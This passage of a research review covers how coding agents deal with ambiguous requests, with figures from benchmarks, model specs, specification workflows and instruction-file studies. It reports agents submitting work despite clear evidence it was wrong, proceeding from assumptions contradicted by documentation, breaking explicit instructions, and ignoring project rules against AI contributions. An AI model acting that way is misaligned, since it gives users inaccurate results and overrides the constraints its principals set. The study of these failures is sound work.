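Offering two versions is useful when two interpretations of a request cover most of the possibilities. If each has a 45% chance of being right, building both reduces the chance of missing what the user wants from 55% to 10%. The user then has to compare the versions, and somebody has to remove the rejected one from the code. If one sentence can describe the difference, as with page buttons and infinite scroll, asking the user to choose gets the same answer without building either.

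### What developers tell their models

OpenAI's Model Spec describes how the company wants its models to behave. The 29 October 2026 version puts faithfulness to human intent first among five values. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that as models take more consequential actions, they need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive".

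The Spec also warns against inferring too much about what a user wants. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes a passage saying that a model that follows instructions only literally "fails to use its capabilities where they are most needed", but that one that "privately decides what someone 'really' wants" undermines human agency. The model can point out consequences that the user has overlooked, but shouldn't treat its prediction of what the user might eventually choose "as a decision the user has already made".

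According to the German site KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), the model should disclose its assumption or ask, rather than decide silently, when something is unclear or sensitive or an action is expensive. In the Spec's example, an agent pays bills automatically but checks with the user when the bank details on a bill have changed. The rule also favours asking here, because even if 99% of such changes are genuine, a 1% chance of sending 10,000 to a fraudster means an expected loss of 100, which probably far outweighs the inconvenience of a short question.

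Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. The example of the changed bank details is arguably one of these. The examples are less helpful to an agent that is 90% sure how a user wants a report sorted. The advice isn't entirely new. Mowshowitz records in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* that an earlier version of the Spec included the guideline "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate". OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully follow the Spec.

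In its constitution for Claude, the counterpart to the Spec, Anthropic similarly asks the model to read requests neither too literally nor too liberally. For the payment retry, that would mean preventing double charges without also issuing refunds. Anthropic also says it trains Claude to ask clarifying questions when a task is ambiguous.

### How often Claude Code stops to ask

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examined about 500,000 Claude Code sessions. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. According to the software company Cosmic, Claude asked in 16.4% of turns on the most complex tasks, and users interrupted in 7.1%. Baumann and colleagues' figure of about 3% doesn't necessarily conflict with this, because it covers sessions of every difficulty and a different group of users.

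A separate sample shows the most common reasons why Claude stopped:

| Reason | Share of stops |
|---|---|
| To offer a choice between approaches | 35% |
| To get diagnostic information or test results | 21% |
| To clarify a vague or incomplete request | 13% |
| To ask for missing passwords or access | 12% |
| To get approval before acting | 11% |

Users most often interrupted Claude to supply missing technical context or corrections (32% of interruptions), while only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements. Claude might have avoided some of the interruptions for context or corrections by asking first. Claude classified the reasons, and Anthropic cautions that Claude may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions, and that features such as plan mode may affect the figures.

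Half of Claude Code's turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, while the longest 0.1% lasted more than 45 minutes. On a short turn, a wrong guess usually wastes little time, so it often makes sense for the agent to build something and let the user react. Experienced users seem to work this way. They were about twice as likely as new users to let Claude run without approving each action, but they also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. A user who leaves the agent alone for 45 minutes can't catch a wrong guess as early, and has more to gain from a question at the start.

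## Do coding agents ask the right questions?

A coding agent can weigh the cost of a question only after noticing that something is missing. It then has to ask about the right thing, in a form the user can answer, and act on the reply. Several benchmarks test these skills by hiding part of what a task requires and letting the agent ask for it. One way to compare their results is to calculate how much of the lost performance the questions recover:

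share recovered = (success with questions − success without questions) / (success with full information − success without questions)

An agent that solves 10% of tasks without asking, 50% when it can ask and 90% with full information has recovered half the loss.

### Gaps that only a person can fill

In April 2026, Trinh and colleagues at the data company Scale AI released HiL-Bench, which has 300 tasks. Half involve changing an existing software project. The other half involve writing a query in SQL, the standard language for retrieving information from databases. People planted 1,131 gaps in the tasks, an average of 3.8 each:

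| Type of gap | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Missing information | 42% | The user wants "overcrowded" schools, but nothing says how full a school must be. |
| Ambiguous request | 36% | The user wants "countries in the Middle East", which people define differently. |
| Contradiction | 22% | The user asks about schools in northern California but names southern ones. |

Many gaps become visible only during the work. For example, an agent that has to filter by "overall" rating may open the database and find seven rating columns with similar names.

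The agent can send questions to a tool that stands in for the user. A language model behind the tool compares each question with the list of planted gaps. If the question targets one of them, the tool returns the prepared answer. Otherwise it returns "irrelevant question". A vague request for more detail therefore gets no answer, and a message that asks about several gaps gets the answer to only one.

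### Scoring the questions

Trinh and colleagues score the questions with two measures and then combine them:

- precision = relevant questions / all questions asked
- recall = gaps resolved / all gaps in the task
- Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five gaps, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which each resolve a different gap. Its recall is 4/5, or 80%, but its precision is 4/50, or 8%. Its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.80 / 0.88, or 14.5%. An ordinary average of the two would be 44%, so the formula heavily penalises an agent that finds gaps by asking about everything. An agent that resolved the same four gaps with five questions would score 80%.

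Ask-F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, which doesn't always match what a user would prefer. One agent might ask ten questions and resolve all five gaps in a task, for an Ask-F1 of 66.7%. Another might ask four relevant questions and resolve four gaps, for 88.9%. The second agent scores higher but fails the task, because a correct solution depends on resolving every gap. If each question takes the user five minutes, the first agent's six extra questions take up half an hour, which is worthwhile if a failed task wastes an hour.

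### What happened when agents had to decide

Trinh and colleagues gave each model three attempts at every task and counted the task as solved if any attempt succeeded. The model had all the missing information from the start in one condition and had to decide whether to use the tool in the other.

| Tasks and model | Solved with full information | Solved when it could ask | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
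| SQL: GPT-5.3-Codex | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% |
| SQL: GPT-5.4 | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% |
| SQL: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% |
| SQL: Claude Opus 4.6 | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% |
| Software: GPT-5.3-Codex | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% |
| Software: GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% |
| Software: Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% |
| Software: Claude Opus 4.6 | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% |

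Without the tool, the models solved almost nothing. If we treat that baseline as zero, Claude Opus 4.6's questions recovered about 43% of the loss on SQL tasks and 14% on software tasks. GPT-5.4's questions recovered about 20% and 2%, respectively.

These low figures are partly due to the rule that missing one gap fails the whole task, which is how Claude could find most of the gaps in the SQL tasks and still fail most of the tasks. If Claude had an independent 61% chance of resolving each gap in an SQL task with four gaps, it would resolve all four in about 14% of attempts. It would do so in at least one of three attempts about 36% of the time, which is close to the 39.3% it achieved.

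All four models did worse on software tasks. Trinh and colleagues suggest that models know common programming practice so well that they fill a gap with the usual choice without noticing that anything was missing. A term like "overcrowded", by contrast, has no usual definition to fall back on.

The models also failed in different ways. The GPT models asked fewer than two questions per task on average, although the tasks averaged nearly four gaps, and they tended to continue working from a wrong assumption. In one task, the documentation stated that a column called "economic_resilience" did not exist in the live database, but GPT-5.4 used it anyway to find places with stable economic conditions. Gemini asked 6.6 questions per SQL task, but only about a third were relevant.

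Claude investigated at length and sometimes recognised that it was stuck, but submitted an answer anyway. Trinh and colleagues consider this distinctive of Claude, but the difference was small when the models could ask questions. In 40% of the SQL failures where Claude pursued the wrong goal or made something up, it submitted work despite clear evidence that the work was wrong. The other models did so in 29% to 35% of such failures. Claude's figure comes from only 20 failures.

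### Much better scores from newer models

The leaderboard that Trinh and colleagues maintain includes many newer models. These were some of the scores in early December 2026:

| Model | Score |
|---|---|
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 79.67 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 77.33 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 65.32 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 59.00 |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 38.33 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.33 |
| GPT-5.4 | 9.67 |

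The leaderboard's scores appear to be percentages of tasks solved, but they aren't comparable with the paper's, where Claude Opus 4.6 scored 24% across both kinds of task. The best score on the leaderboard is about twice that of Claude Opus 4.6. Progress has been uneven, since GPT-5.6 Sol scored lower than GPT-5.5.

The improvement could come from better questions or from better use of the answers, and a single score can't separate the two. Two-thirds of the tasks are public, so some developers may have trained their models on similar ones. Even so, agents are still worse at asking questions than at coding. Scale Labs, the company's research arm, lists Claude Opus 5 at 99.4% on SWE-Bench Pro V2, a newer version of the benchmark that supplied HiL-Bench's software tasks. The same model scores 57 on HiL-Bench. It ran in different agent software on the two benchmarks, and half of HiL-Bench is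 SQL, so not all of the difference is due to poor questions.

### Noticing, asking and using the answer

An older benchmark, *Ambig-SWE* (Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), tests each step separately. A language model shortened the 500 issues in SWE-bench Verified until they lacked the details needed for a solution. A second model played the person who had filed the issue and used the full text to answer questions.

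To test whether agents notice missing information, the researchers gave each agent either the full issue or the short version and told it that it could ask questions. They varied how strongly the instructions encouraged asking.

| Model and instructions | Asked about a complete issue | Failed to ask about an incomplete one |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, told to ask if anything is unclear | 8% | 44% |
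| Claude Sonnet 4, told that success depends on asking | 3% | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, told that success depends on asking | 93% | 6% |
| Qwen 3 Coder, under either instruction | 0% | 100% |

Stronger encouragement to ask questions helped Claude distinguish issues with missing information from complete ones. Llama asked nearly every time, whether or not anything was missing, and Qwen never asked. But the test counted only questions in the first three turns, so an agent that sensibly read the project first and asked later would have counted as failing to notice the missing information.

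Vijayvargiya and colleagues required every agent to ask questions so that they could compare them. Claude Sonnet 4 asked about four questions per task and Qwen about six, but both got roughly the same amount of information from the answers. Claude read the code first and then asked about things it couldn't find there, such as which input causes the failure. DeepSeek-V2 often asked about details of the code that the person reporting the problem didn't know.

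Some agents made poor use of the answers. Qwen sometimes asked which files to change, received the answer, and searched the project for them anyway. Claude Sonnet 3.5 solved 39.6% of the tasks and the smaller Claude Haiku 3.5 solved 26.8%, though they obtained almost the same amount of information. Most of this difference probably comes from Haiku being weaker at programming, since each model solved up to about 80% as many tasks as it did with the full issues. The researchers instead take the difference as a sign that models vary in how well they use answers.

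Claude Sonnet 4 did best by that measure, solving 89% as many tasks with questions as with full issues. Because it could solve some tasks without asking, questions recovered less than 89% of the success it lost when details were missing. Across all the models, questions raised success by at most 74% over not asking, so they recovered at most about 77% of the loss for Claude Sonnet 4 and 63% for Claude Sonnet 3.5. All these models are now old, and the instructions for this part of the study told them that the user was holding back useful details.

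### Building whole programs from incomplete requests

A request for a whole new program usually leaves out more than a bug report does. In SWE-Clar, the benchmark based on real freelance jobs, Li, Wang and colleagues let agents ask a simulated client as many questions as they liked before writing any code. They compared two smaller models under three conditions:

| Tasks that passed every acceptance test | GPT-5.6 Luna | GLM-5.3 Flash |
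|---|---|---|
| No questions | 6% | 5% |
| Questions before coding | 49% | 39% |
| All requirements supplied | 75% | 71% |
| Share of the loss recovered | 62.3% | 51.5% |

The best model, GPT-6 Astra, also asked questions before coding when it achieved its 67% success rate. The researchers ran only the two smaller models under all three conditions, so it is unknown how much of its own loss GPT-6 Astra recovered by asking.

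Agents tended to stop asking questions too early. When they ended the conversation, the nine models had, on average, obtained complete information about only 34% to 54% of the hidden requirements. Their programs still met 78% to 89% of all the requirements, so they must have worked out many of the other hidden requirements from partial answers and the files they had.

Even after getting an answer, agents sometimes wrote code that didn't reflect it. The researchers gave a separate copy of each agent the same conversation history and asked it questions about what the client wanted. For 6% to 8% of the requirements, the copy explained the requirement correctly but the agent's program failed the corresponding tests. In one task, GPT-5.6 Luna correctly explained that the program should report an error if the historical data was malformed, but return an empty result if the data was valid but empty.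 Its code first converted all input into a list, which turned one kind of malformed data into a valid empty list.

In another experiment, agents could keep asking questions while they wrote the code. The success rate fell from 49% to 26% for GPT-5.6 Luna and from 39% to 13% for GLM-5.3 Flash. The researchers suspect that the agents confused outdated assumptions with newer answers. The result may not apply to real clients, who don't know every requirement from the start.

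*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the even larger task of recreating 480 open-source projects in 12 programming languages. The initial request was about a twenty-fifth as long as the full requirements document. Agents could ask up to 16 questions, and each reply covered at most three points. Claude Opus 4.8 passed the most test cases (38.2%). GPT-5.5 uncovered more of the hidden requirements (73.7%, compared with 69.6% for Claude Opus 4.8) but passed slightly fewer test cases (37.2%).

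More questions didn't always help. On 50 of the smaller projects, GLM-5.1 passed 22.9% of cases when it could ask 8 questions, 37.4% with 16 and 34.4% with 24. The small drop from 16 to 24 may be chance. The model uncovered more requirements with the extra eight questions, but it didn't pass more cases.

Peng and colleagues conclude that asking questions closed only part of the gap in performance between the short request and the full document, though they don't say what share. Finding the information was not the only difficulty, because even when the researchers attached all the available answers to the short request, four of the six models still did worse than with the full document, which organises the same requirements.

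The form of the information mattered even more in another experiment. Agents could normally get some example inputs and outputs by asking. When GLM-5.1 received these examples as runnable files, its pass rate on the smaller projects rose from 37.4% to 61.8%, even though it uncovered slightly fewer of the hidden requirements. The researchers attribute the gain to being able to run the examples and fix mistakes immediately. Some of it may instead come from having every example, since an agent that has to ask may not collect them all.

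### Questions that matter, and the turns they take

A question can be relevant to a task even if its answer wouldn't change the result. *From Questions to Decisions* (Zhou, 2026) tested four leading models on 43 planning problems, such as assigning nurses to shifts. Some of the hidden facts would change the best plan, while others had similar wording but made no difference. The models uncovered 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that didn't, so their questions were only slightly better than indiscriminate ones.

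Agents' questions also depend on what is missing from the request. *AM-Bench* (2026) estimates that answering the questions agents asked would raise success by about 15 percentage points when the goal was missing or unclear. When the request left out a constraint, answers would reduce the loss in success by only 0.1 points, leaving a loss of 33.6 points. As with finance conventions, an agent can finish the task without knowing about a constraint that nobody mentioned.

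Each exchange also takes up the user's time. Li, Wu and Chang (2026), in *ClarEval*, made 2,250 vague tasks out of 750 short programming problems and measured how soon agents obtained the missing details:

average turns to clarify = sum of the turns in which the agent obtained each detail / number of details obtained

If an agent learns two details from its first message and a third from its fourth, its average is (1 + 1 + 4) / 3 = 2 turns. GPT-5-Coder averaged 1.49 turns and obtained 95% of the missing details. It usually put several questions into one message. Qwen2.5-Coder averaged 2.40 turns and obtained 64%. It might ask about the type of data, wait for the reply, and only then ask about the sorting order.

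The average ignores details the agent never obtained, so it can make an agent that gives up look better than it is. Aider, a coding tool running GPT-5, averaged 1.58 turns but obtained only 40% of the details. Li, Wu and Chang therefore add a second score, which gives less credit for late answers and divides the total credit by the number of all missing details. A detail obtained in turn t earns 1 / log₂(t + 1) points, which is 1 in the first turn, 0.63 in the second and 0.5 in the third. GPT-5-Coder scores 0.72, Qwen2.5-Coder 0.37 and Aider 0.29.

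HiL-Bench instead encourages agents to send each question in a separate message, because its tool answers at most one per message.

In ClarEval, GPT-4o solved 8.94% of the vague tasks and 89.02% once the researchers had supplied the missing details. An agent would have to ask for all of those details to gain the full 80 points, and ClarEval doesn't measure how much of that gain an agent's own questions achieve.

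### Do these tests exaggerate the need to ask?

For HiL-Bench, Trinh and colleagues kept a task only if their reference models solved it at most 5% of the time without the tool for asking questions. They also rejected any gap that an agent could fill by searching the project or guessing a common default, such as retrying three times. The fall from 90.7% to 39.3% is therefore weak evidence about ordinary requests, which leave out many things an agent can find or guess. TiGanEval, by contrast, tests whether agents can find missing requirements in the project.

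HiL-Bench also can't give credit for reasonable alternatives to asking a question. An analyst who doesn't know what counts as a "quick" pit stop might choose a time limit, put it in the first line of the query and mention it to the user, who could easily change it. That query fails unless the limit happens to match the benchmark's hidden one.

SWE-Clar has a related problem because its acceptance tests depend on how each program is started and what form its output takes. Agents learn some of these details from the client, and their instructions tell them to ask. Without the client, an agent could write a useful program that fails the tests because one of its commands has a different name. The success rates without questions, 5% and 6%, are therefore probably lower than they would be if a real client judged the programs, which makes the questions look more valuable than they are.

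However, there is a good reason to use gaps that nobody could guess: if guessing were possible, a lucky agent would score as well as one that asked. Unguessable requirements made Haing and colleagues' results hard to interpret because the models had no way to ask about them. Here, the agent can ask, so not asking is a real failure. Such gaps also exist in real work, since a company's own definition of an overcrowded school may not appear in any file.

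HiL-Bench is better suited to comparing how well agents ask questions than to estimating how often they should ask, because all its tasks contain at least three gaps. It never tests whether an agent can refrain from asking when a request is complete. Ambig-SWE does, and Llama's result shows why this matters, since an agent that asked every time would have noticed every incomplete issue but also asked needless questions about the complete ones.

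### Can models learn to ask?

Ordinary training gives models little reason to ask good questions. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) starts from the premise that models have no signal for reducing uncertainty, so they favour safe, generic questions. Trinh and colleagues tried to supply such a signal through reinforcement learning. They trained Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 HiL-Bench tasks of one kind and tested it on 30 others of each kind.

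The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a gap and lost 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one. At the end, it also earned points equal to the fraction of the task's gaps it had found. In a task with four gaps, a question that finds a new one adds 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so asking raises the expected score whenever the chance of finding a new gap is above 0.1 / 0.65, or about 15%. An agent that finds four of five gaps scores 1.2 + 0.8 = 2.0 points if it asks four questions, but 1.2 − 4.6 + 0.8 = −2.6 if it asks 50.

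After training, the model asked more relevant questions, found more gaps and solved more tasks. Training on either SQL or software tasks also improved its questions on the other kind, though by less than training on that kind directly. Trinh and colleagues infer that the model learned a general skill of recognising what it can't work out alone. That is plausible, but both kinds of task use the same tool and the same types of planted gap, and there were only 30 test tasks. Every training task had gaps, so the model had no chance to learn when a request needs no questions.

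Later methods train on both clear and unclear requests. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that instructions alone weren't enough, because models either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to help. Their method, CIGAsk, uses two rewards. One depends on whether the request really was ambiguous, which teaches the model when to ask. The other teaches it how to ask, by measuring how much the user's reply helps a second model predict the correct answer:

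gain = log P(correct answer | request, reply) − log P(correct answer | request)

If a reply raises the probability of the correct answer from 10% to 40%, the gain is log 4, or about 1.4. If the reply to a vague question leaves the probability at 10%, the gain is zero.

*CLEAT* (2026) tests another trained method on both vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague ones and correctly decided whether to ask in 83.95% of all cases. These were general instructions rather than long coding tasks, where gaps may appear only after hours of work.

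The filter in *CONTRA* helped four existing coding agents choose better questions without retraining their models. The filter's developers have not yet measured whether this saves programmers effort over longer sessions.

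## Can more of the intent be written into tests and specifications?

A user's answer to a clarifying question usually stays in the chat, where the next agent to work on the project may never see it. If the user writes the answer into a test or specification, people and agents can consult it later, and a program can check at least part of it. Developers who use coding agents call any document that describes what to build a "specification", which is a looser use of the word than Zave and Jackson's.

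### The case for writing it down first

Writing a requirement down forces people to notice decisions they would otherwise leave to the model, before any code depends on them. Onagh and Nayebi (2026), in *How Specification Explicitness Shapes Failure in LLM-Generated Code*, tested this with 72 people who had studied requirements engineering. Each wrote a short Python program with ChatGPT-4o's help. In one task, the program had to suggest meeting times that fit around a day's other events. The task description doesn't say, for example, whether one meeting may start the moment another ends.

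A third of the participants started without a template. Another third first filled in a short template covering the goal, inputs, outputs, acceptance criteria, constraints and assumptions. The rest filled in a longer one, which also asked for edge cases, forbidden behaviour, rules that must always hold, and ways to choose between equally valid results. Compared with no template, the short one reduced failures on hidden tests by 8.7% and the long one by 47.2%.

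The long template also made people better judges of their programs. Without it, they overestimated how well their code would do on the hidden tests by about 23 percentage points. They wrote better code when they used the template, but were more cautious about how well that code would do.

The hidden tests suited the long template because the researchers sorted them into categories, such as edge cases and tie-breaking, that match its headings. ChatGPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might handle more edge cases unprompted. Still, the short template's weak result suggests that having a specification matters less than whether it defines the intended behavior in ambiguous cases.

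### Letting the user choose between programs

Few users will fill in a long template, and those who do can still overlook a case. *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization* (Lahiri et al., 2022) introduced TiCoder, a tool that looks for the unclear cases itself. A language model writes many programs and tests for the same request. TiCoder runs every test on every program, asks the user whether a test on which the programs disagree matches their intent, and discards the programs that conflict with the answer.

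Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, gives the example of a request to remove duplicates from a list of numbers. It could mean keeping one copy of each number or dropping every number that appears more than once. Suppose the model writes four programs:

- A keeps the first copy of each number.
- B keeps the last copy of each number.
- C drops every number that appears more than once.
- D keeps one copy of each number and sorts the result.

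TiCoder gives each test a score:

score = size of the smaller group / size of the larger group

The test splits the programs into those that pass and those that fail. An even split scores 1, and either answer then eliminates half of the programs.

| Test | A | B | C | D | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 2, 3] gives [1, 2, 3] | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | 0/4 = 0 |
| [1, 1] gives [1] | Pass | Pass | Fail | Pass | 1/3 = 0.33 |
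| [1, 2, 3, 2, 4] gives [1, 2, 3, 4] | Pass | Fail | Fail | Pass | 2/2 = 1 |

TiCoder asks the user about the third test. If the user approves it, TiCoder discards B and C and keeps the test with the code to catch later mistakes. A second question, whether [3, 1, 3] should give [3, 1], would distinguish A from D.

This method finds an ambiguity only if the model's own programs differ on it, and Haing and colleagues found that these programs often share the same wrong guess. If all the candidates leave the list unsorted, a test of the sorting order scores zero and goes last in the queue. Lahiri adds that producing enough different candidates takes a lot of computation for large pieces of code.

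### Do users understand what they approve?

Users may approve tests without thinking. In *LLM-based Test-driven Interactive Code Generation*, Fakhoury, Naik and colleagues (2024) asked 15 programmers to find the correct program, if there was one, among an AI assistant's suggestions for each of three short tasks. Each programmer did one task with no tests, one where they approved or rejected two tests, and one where they supplied the expected results themselves.

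| | No tests | Approve or reject | Supply the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 40% | 84% | 64% |
| Average time | 328 seconds | 284 seconds | 254 seconds |
| Reported mental load (out of 100) | 45 | 28 | 30 |

Approving or rejecting tests clearly improved accuracy. The smaller gain from supplying results could be due to chance, as could the differences in time. Both versions significantly reduced reported mental load.

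In one task, both tests the programmers saw expected the wrong result, and everyone who had to approve or reject them rejected both, so the programmers weren't simply approving everything. They found it harder to produce a correct answer than to recognise one. When asked for the smallest number missing from [1, 2, 4, 6], counting from 0, half of those who had to supply the answer wrote 3, while everyone who saw the correct answer, 0, approved it.

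A mistake at this stage makes TiCoder discard every correct program, so Fakhoury and colleagues consider it essential that users can skip a test. The programmers judged code against a description they had been given, so the study doesn't show how well people recognise their own unstated requirements.

Asking a simulated user one yes-or-no question raised GPT-4's success rate on a set of short Python problems from 67% to 82%, and asking five raised it to 84%. The simulated user answered from a correct solution and never made a mistake, so real users would gain less.

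### Rules that cover many inputs

A property-based test checks whether a rule holds for many automatically generated inputs, instead of checking for one expected output. One such rule is that the shares must add up to the bill. The program that rounds each share breaks this rule for about two in three bills split three ways, so the chance that ten random bills would all miss the fault is (1/3)^10, or about 1 in 59,000.

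A rule can be too weak, though. A program that charges one diner 100.00 and the others nothing also produces shares that add up to the bill. Lahiri describes a similar flaw in a specification for finding the elements that two lists have in common. It required everything in the result to appear in both lists, but did not require everything in both lists to appear in the result. A program that always returned an empty list would satisfy it, yet expert reviewers had rated the specification strong.

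One way to find such flaws is to alter a correct output and see whether the rule rejects it. If the shares of the bill are changed from 33.34, 33.33 and 33.33 to 100.00, 0.00 and 0.00, the rule still accepts them, so it is too weak. Adding a requirement that the shares differ by at most one cent fixes it.

A metamorphic test checks that the output responds as it should to a change in the input, which is useful when nobody knows the right output. For example, Ye and colleagues check that a stock split leaves a trading program's positions unchanged. These rules also need care, because one that sounds reasonable can reject a correct program. If a test requires that listing the diners in a different order not change what anyone pays, the program that loses a cent passes, because everyone pays 33.33, but a program that gives the odd cent to the first person on the list fails.

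Language models can write rules in addition to examples. Lahiri reports that model-written rules caught one in eight real bugs in a collection from large Java projects. Lahiri also points out that only the user can say whether a specification is correct, so somebody still has to check the rules with the user.

### Specification-first workflows

Some tools have the agent and the user prepare documents before coding starts. *The Spec Growth Engine* (2026) describes two such tools. Amazon's Kiro produces requirements, then a design, then a list of tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit starts with a project-wide "constitution", followed by a specification, a plan and tasks. These documents are in ordinary language, so they don't pass or fail when the code changes, as a test does.

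For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced*, Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 practitioners, including eight who had built tools for spec-driven development, and studied Reddit discussions and 266 public projects. Most of the practitioners said that specifications made agents more reliable, but they couldn't separate this from the effect of better models. One team on Reddit compared spec-driven development with direct prompting. The spec-driven approach used two to three times as many tokens (the units of text that models process and companies charge for) and took about twice as long, and the team couldn't show that the code was better.

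Controlled evidence is scarce. In *SpecFirst* (Chen, Chang and colleagues, 2026), agents had to recreate 200 command-line programs from their documentation and a copy they could run but not read. Having one agent explore the program and write a specification before another wrote the code improved test pass rates by 6.9% to 21.3% across four models. The written record probably helped agents keep track of what they had learned. In one run without it, an agent read a list of the program's groups of functions early on, never mentioned six of them again, and failed 126 tests as a result. But these agents could check any behaviour by running the existing program, and a user with an idea for new software has nothing like it to consult.

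*Spec Kit Agents* (Taghavi and Bhavani, 2026) tests the effect of checking each document in a specification-first workflow against the project's code. Adding these checks raised an LLM judge's quality ratings by 0.15 points on a scale from 1 to 5. This gain is small and doesn't show whether the workflow itself is better than direct prompting.

Long specifications also take time to read. Agents drafted most of the specifications that Agarwal and colleagues heard about, and most people who used the tools read only parts of them or had another agent review them. If the same agent writes the specification, the code and the tests, one misunderstanding can end up in all three. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that people concentrate on the acceptance criteria, which say what counts as correct.

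Whether a specification saves time overall depends on the size of the task. Suppose that writing and reading one takes 30 minutes and halves a 40% chance of building the wrong thing. If a wrong build wastes two hours, the specification saves an expected 24 minutes, less than the time spent on it. If a wrong build wastes ten hours, the expected saving is two hours. Most of the practitioners skipped specifications for small tasks.

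Another objection is that people discover some needs only once they have something to try. The practitioners found this too. They revised their specifications as they worked, and some built a prototype first when they had only a vague idea. A specification can accommodate this if people keep updating it, but they often don't. For example, the document may still list a 30-minute login limit after the team has decided on 60. A test of the 30-minute limit would fail once the limit changed, which would alert the team, but someone would still have to decide which figure was right.

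### Do project instruction files help?

Many projects contain a file of standing instructions, usually called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent receives at the start of every session. It might explain how to run the tests or which coding conventions to follow. Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, ran four agents with and without such files. Files written by developers raised the success rate by 2.4% on average, which could be chance, and files written by language models slightly lowered it. The model-written files increased costs by at least 20%, and the developer-written files by up to 19%.

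*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (Khatri, 2026) also found no clear effect on success in 288 runs with two agents, although the experiment could easily have missed a moderate one. In the failures Khatri examined, the agents lacked programming skill rather than facts about the project.

These results are weak evidence against writing intent down, because both studies measured success with hidden tests, and many standing instructions concern things that tests don't check. Gloaguen and colleagues had also rewritten the tasks in their new benchmark to be detailed and precise, which left less for the file to add. The files did change how agents worked. When the file mentioned the tool uv, agents used it 1.6 times per task, and they almost never used it otherwise. In one of Khatri's projects, the file included a warning that the full set of tests took more than 20 minutes, and Claude Code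 ran the full set less often. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend including only instructions that an agent couldn't find elsewhere in the project, such as unusual conventions.

### Rules that agents read and break

The most common complaint in Tang and colleagues' sessions was that agents broke explicit constraints, and agents break standing instructions too. *Do They Do as They Are Told?* (Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues, 2026) used scripts to check whether agents' changes to real projects followed these instructions. Agents always followed 54.4% of the 2,053 instructions that could be checked and never followed 37.3%. Each instruction was typically checked against only three changes, and in a sample of the scripts, about three in ten didn't check the instruction faithfully. But the split between "always" and "never" remained when the researchers excluded instructions with fewer than five relevant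 changes.

The wording of an instruction can greatly affect whether an agent follows it. In *Do Coding Agents Follow AGENTS.md?*, Tsuchida, Fan and colleagues (2026) added one rule to the instruction files for 86 tasks, telling the agent to put a particular comment in every Python function it added or changed. The table shows the percentage of sessions in which the agent did so for every function.

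| Model | "Add…" | "Add… because…" | "If you change…" | "Never change… without…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 78.0 | 77.2 | 64.2 | 70.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 71.6 | 49.4 | 35.6 | 17.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 6.7 | 20.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 |

The experiment used one sentence for each style and one rather odd rule, so these rates may not apply to other instructions. Even so, the strongest model broke a simple, direct instruction in more than a fifth of sessions.

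Agents do worst with rules that require them to refuse work or hand it over to a person. *A First Look at Coding Agents' Compliance with AI Contribution Rules* (Yang, He and Zhou, 2026) tested four agents on projects with rules about AI-written contributions, and none complied with rules of this kind. In the runs without any reminder, the agents opened the relevant policy file only 3.5% of the time. Reading it wouldn't have solved the problem, because quoting the ban on AI contributions in the request raised refusals to just 10% for GPT-5.5 and left the other three agents at zero.

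Having a program enforce the rule is more reliable. A project can run its own formatting check on every change instead of asking the agent to do so, and it can withhold the permissions an agent would need to break a rule. Enforcement also helps with instructions such as running a formatting check because, as Voria and colleagues point out, the finished files don't show whether the agent obeyed.

### What can a program check?

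Some requirements that seem to need human judgement can be checked automatically. For example, after every change, a program could repeat Ma and colleagues' check that a demo really uses its library. Other requirements do need a person's judgement, or depend on a decision that nobody has made yet.

| What the user wants | Can a program check it? |
|---|---|
| A particular result for a particular input | Yes, with an example test |
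| A relationship that holds for every input, such as shares that add up to the bill | Yes, on as many inputs as the tool tries |
| A convention visible in the files, such as a comment in each function | Usually, with a script that inspects the code |
| A way of working, such as running a formatting check | Only if something records or enforces it |
| A fast page | Only after somebody chooses a time limit |
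| A screen that people understand at a glance | No, somebody has to watch people use it |
| A fair way to assign the odd cent | Not until the user decides what is fair |

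## How can an evaluation score intent fairly?

To score whether an agent met an unstated requirement, an evaluator must first write the requirement down. The written version then becomes the right answer, so an agent that made a different but sensible choice fails. For the bill splitter, a strict test that makes the first diner pay the odd cent rejects equally good programs, while a loose test that only splits 90.00 accepts a program that loses the cent. If the evaluator treats each test's result as final, the strict test is incomplete and the loose test is unsound, in Barr and colleagues' terms.

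An evaluator could avoid unfair failures by putting every requirement in the request, but then the agent would have nothing left to infer.

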